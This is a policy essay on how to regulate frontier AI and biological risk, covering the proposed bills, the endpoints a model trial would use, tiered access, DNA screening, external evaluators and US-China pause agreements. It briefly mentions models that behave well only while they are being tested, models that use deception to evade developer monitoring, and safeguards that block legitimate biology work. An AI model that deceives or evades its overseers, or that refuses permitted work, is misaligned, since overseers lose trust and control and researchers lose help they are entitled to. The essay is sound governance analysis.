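Just Security makes the main argument for a mandatory rule, which is that a voluntary one cannot bind a reckless company or one that changes its mind. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By December, members of Congress had put forward three other proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*,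 compare. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models:

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Approval before each release | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government safety standards, with tests before internal use as well as release |
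| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes |

Testing before internal use matters because a model can do damage before its release. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in a letter to the Senate complaining of secrecy about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. A rule that applied only to releases would not cover these incidents.

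Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. In the scenario that Gan borrowed from the AI Futures Project, AI also takes 18 months to go from being able to automate software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything.

### What would a trial of an AI model measure?

In a drug trial, researchers choose an outcome, called an endpoint, in advance and then measure it in patients. An approval process for AI would be hard to run fairly without something similar.

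Computer security comes closest. Testers can give a model a program with a known flaw and see whether the model exploits it. Trump's order tells the National Security Agency to build a classified test of this kind. But the test measures an ability that defenders also need to find and repair flaws, so it can't show whether releasing a model would do more harm than good. It can identify the models that need a closer look, which is how the order uses it.

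For biological weapons, a model's score on virology questions is a surrogate endpoint for the outcome that matters, which is whether the model helps people do dangerous laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 scored twice as well as expert virologists on such questions, yet novices with AI completed the core series of tasks in Hong's trial no more often than novices without it. Regulators could demand a larger trial than Hong's, which had 153 participants. If 6% of novices succeed without AI and 12% with it, a trial would need about 700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

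A trial like that would take far longer than 30 days. Teran notes that OpenAI was releasing a new version of GPT-5 roughly every six weeks in spring 2026, so the results would describe a model that the company had already replaced. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a meeting where one participant said that research shaping policy in 2025 had used models created in 2022.

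A regulator could test a model's safeguards by paying experts to get past them. If 3,000 attempts fail, then by the rule of three, fewer than one attempt in 1,000 would probably succeed. This is weaker evidence of safety than a drug trial with no side effects in 3,000 patients, because attackers look for weaknesses, share methods that work, and can make millions of attempts. A model's behaviour also changes when someone retrains it or connects it to other software, whereas an approved pill keeps the same formula.

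Loss of control has no accepted endpoint at all, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts.

Congress would also have to decide which harms count. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July version of that bill from Rep. Trahan's office, defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An event that killed a million people would cause 20,000 times as many deaths as that threshold. With such a low threshold, regulators could learn from smaller disasters before a larger one, but they might spend most of their time on dangers that society can already correct.

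### Deciding who gets dangerous tools and data

Approval applies to everyone at once, but a biologist designing a vaccine needs more access than an anonymous stranger. Graded access requires people to prove more about themselves to use more dangerous tools.

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes two such schemes. Carter and Butchello's proposal for NTI sorts biological AI tools into four levels of risk. Anyone could use a program that predicts how proteins interact, but someone who wanted a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens would have to describe the project and have an institution oversee it. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five levels for biological data, modelled on laboratory safety levels. The strictest level would apply to new data that link a virus's genes to its ability to spread, cause severe disease or escape immunity.

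There is some evidence that restricting data works. Two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left certain viral data out of training. Leaving out that data could also make a model less useful to people who design vaccines. Scientists need to share data quickly in an outbreak, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that access controls could hinder this.

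Universities have little reason to cooperate with tiered access. The article on tiered access, by an academic who sits on promotion committees, notes that these committees reward scientists for publishing code and models openly. They would give much less credit for a restricted release, which the scientist would also have to maintain for years. Many capable tools are already public and nobody can recall them, so tiered access can only restrict future releases.

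Screening DNA orders would still help after a dangerous design had leaked, because most people who want to build a virus have to buy its DNA. The scientists who made horsepox ordered the virus's DNA in fragments. A company that screens orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and checks who the customer is.

In the US, screening has relied on voluntary guidance and on conditions attached to federal research money. Even if 95% of suppliers screened their orders voluntarily, a careful attacker would buy from the other 5%. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced in February 2026, would make screening mandatory.

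Analysts cited by Teran think the bill relies too heavily on comparing sequences. AI can design a protein that does the same thing as a known toxin but has an unfamiliar sequence, which would not match any list. They recommend screening for what a sequence is predicted to do. Better detection may mean more false alarms. Suppose one order in a million is malicious and the software wrongly flags one harmless order in 1,000. Staff would have to investigate about 1,000 harmless orders for every malicious one. Even so, most researchers would never notice the check, which makes screening one of the least burdensome rules for science as a whole.

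Rules on dangerous experiments also depend largely on who pays. In May 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to suspend funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities, until a new policy was ready. Suspending grants does not stop privately funded laboratories. US laboratories must register before they handle listed pathogens, whoever pays for the work, but a list is least useful for something that nobody has made before. A licence based on the experiment itself would close both gaps. Its main drawback would be delaying scientists whose work turned out to be harmless, and reviewers would have to judge the danger before anyone had the results.

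### Paying for protection first

Governments can also speed up protection without restricting anyone. In 2020, they paid companies to manufacture COVID-19 vaccines before the trials had finished. Before the next pandemic, they could pay for early trials of vaccines against whole families of viruses and agree on how countries will share blood samples. If preparation had reduced the 197-day wait for a Bundibugyo vaccine trial to 100 days, an outbreak that doubled every month would have been about one-ninth the size when the trial began.

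Much of the money would go on vaccines that nobody ever needs, but the spending could still be worthwhile. The modelled 27.5% chance of another pandemic like COVID-19 within ten years is equivalent to about 3.2% a year. Barnsley and colleagues valued a 100-day vaccine at $14 trillion in such a pandemic. Even if the true value were a twentieth of that, or $700 billion, preparations that reliably delivered such a vaccine would be worth up to about $22 billion a year.

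Choosing which technologies to fund is harder. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange argues that tools useful for both attack and defence, such as AI that designs proteins, are not enough in biology because attackers already have the advantage. He prefers tools that help only defenders, such as software that can tell whether a virus was engineered and which laboratory it came from, since attackers may hold back if they expect to be identified. He also recommends asking how long a rival country or a terrorist group would need to turn a technology into a weapon after learning about it, a question he takes from Jason Matheny, the head of RAND.

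Defensive projects can fail even when the aim is sound. BioWatch, a US programme to detect biological attacks in cities, often gave false alarms over microbes that occur there naturally, and officials lost trust in it. Moulange thinks developers too often publish a tool and assume that vaccine makers will use it. He suggests giving defenders early access and testing in randomised trials whether AI improves their work, as researchers already do with novices. OpenAI has moved towards early access by offering its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, first to vetted partners, including the vaccine maker Moderna.

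Software maintainers have fixed only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic's AI has found, so paying more people to check and fix them would probably protect users better than paying for another tool to find more.

### Letting outsiders watch

Researchers could measure the harm from the painkiller Vioxx because a health plan had records of who took it and who fell ill. Outsiders have no comparable records of what AI companies' unreleased models do unless the companies give them access.

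Two companies began to do so in autumn 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, including METR, that will each work within an agreed scope. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

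These arrangements carry some risk because each additional person with access could leak secrets. A more serious objection is that the companies chose their own evaluators and can end the arrangements. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants audits to be mandatory as well as independent. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. A company that picks its own auditor may still pick a lenient one. The SAFE AI Act would avoid this by using government evaluators.

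Monitoring also achieves little if nobody acts on it. The official who regulated Pirbright knew about the danger in its drains and let the work continue. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the July version of the FRONTIER Act tried to link monitoring to action by combining audits and incident reports with an emergency power. According to Rep. Lieu's office, the AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down and to preserve records of what went wrong.

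A law on incident reports also has to define which near misses count. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares state AI laws with a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act. The draft drops the state laws' requirement that a critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as death or property loss. But it also leaves out cases the state laws include, in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. A federal law should cover those cases because they are early signs that a developer is losing control.

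### Slowing down together

Pacing rules limit how quickly AI becomes more capable, so that safety research has time to catch up. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, limit the growth of a model's capabilities or the resources used to develop it, but CAISI could not set such limits for China.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed an international version. Axios' *First look* reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a "verified slowdown" agreed by the US and China. Companies would disclose everything about their models except the weights, so outsiders could check their safety work. In the timetable Gan (2026) gives in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the two countries make the agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, inspectors would count chips and audit data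 centres.

Gan examines whether such an agreement could last. His model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops alone, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because at first it makes about 81% of its progress by learning from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. This gives the leader some time to spare, but not much. A cap on the leader's monthly risk can raise the risk to the world, because it slows the leader most near the end, when the follower can catch up and have very powerful AI of its own.

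If both countries stop, both become safer, but each is tempted to continue in secret. Inspections deter this only if a country that discovers cheating still has time to respond. That time shrinks during the pause, because computing power keeps doubling every six months and a secret project could use it to advance faster. After a two-year pause, the country that is behind could catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. As the time to respond shrinks, more inspection is necessary, and eventually the burden of inspection outweighs the agreement's value to the countries.

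With Gan's inputs, the agreement to pause can last 18.9 months. It can last 25.5 months if the countries do verified safety research during the pause, and 31.8 months if inspections cost half as much. If inspections cost twice as much, no agreement is possible. The AI Futures Project wants a pause of 60 months.

These figures come from an illustrative scenario, and different assumptions would change them a great deal. The model also leaves out the important risk that inspections may reveal military or commercial secrets to a rival. But the results suggest that cheaper ways to verify what a data centre is doing would make a long pause more realistic, and negotiators could work on these now, even if no one has agreed to a pause. Limiting the growth of computing power during the pause would also help, since that growth shortens the time to respond.

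### Would these rules mostly delay cures?

People who fear that such rules would mainly delay cures can point to the AIDS patients and the children with rotavirus who died waiting. Regulators also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public is more likely to blame them for a bad approval than for a delay.

AI rules have already hindered harmless work. When Anthropic shut down Fable, it cut off all the model's users, whatever they used it for. Scientists told Teran that safeguards on AI models often block legitimate biology. Moulange knows researchers working on pandemic preparedness who had received no special access from any major AI company. Rules like these can slow defenders more than attackers, who may use an open model or find a way around the safeguards.

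The delay a rule causes depends on its design. An average drug takes twelve years, and a 30-day review of a new AI model would delay a drug designed with it by at most about 30 days. An indefinite refusal could cause a much longer delay, particularly if AI starts to shorten clinical trials as well as laboratory work. In a pandemic even a month could be disastrous. In Barnsley's model, each day gained on a COVID-19 vaccine might have saved 36,000 lives. Any approval rule should therefore have an emergency route, with its conditions written in advance.

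The objection is strongest against requiring a licence for every new model, whatever its use. It is much weaker against DNA screening, which delays only the orders it flags, and against controls on a small amount of new virus data. It does not apply to paying for vaccines and repairs, which would bring protection sooner.

### Should some research stop altogether?

Other critics think some research should be banned, not just strictly regulated. Doing research in stages works only if people can survive a failure in the first stage, and requiring approval works only if a test can show that the product is safe. Mirror bacteria might meet neither condition, and banning them would give up few benefits. A ban would also be easier to agree on now, before any company or army depends on the technology.

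Bans can also do harm. Research may continue hidden from inspectors, and a ban on studying a natural danger can leave people unprepared for it, as a ban on coronavirus research would have done before 2020. A ban on risky flu experiments should therefore be narrow enough to let other work on flu vaccines continue.

The hardest case is AI that improves itself without people in charge. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, because CAISI could require a specified level of human oversight. Supporters of a ban can argue that nobody has a reliable test for loss of control and that a failure could be permanent. Opponents can reply that the same automated researchers could work on safety, and that a rival country might ignore the ban.

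A ban could include a condition for ending it. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria said new evidence could change their minds. A ban on automated AI research might end once independent testers had repeatedly tried and failed to defeat a method for overseeing it. Until then, researchers could still use AI for tasks that people can check.
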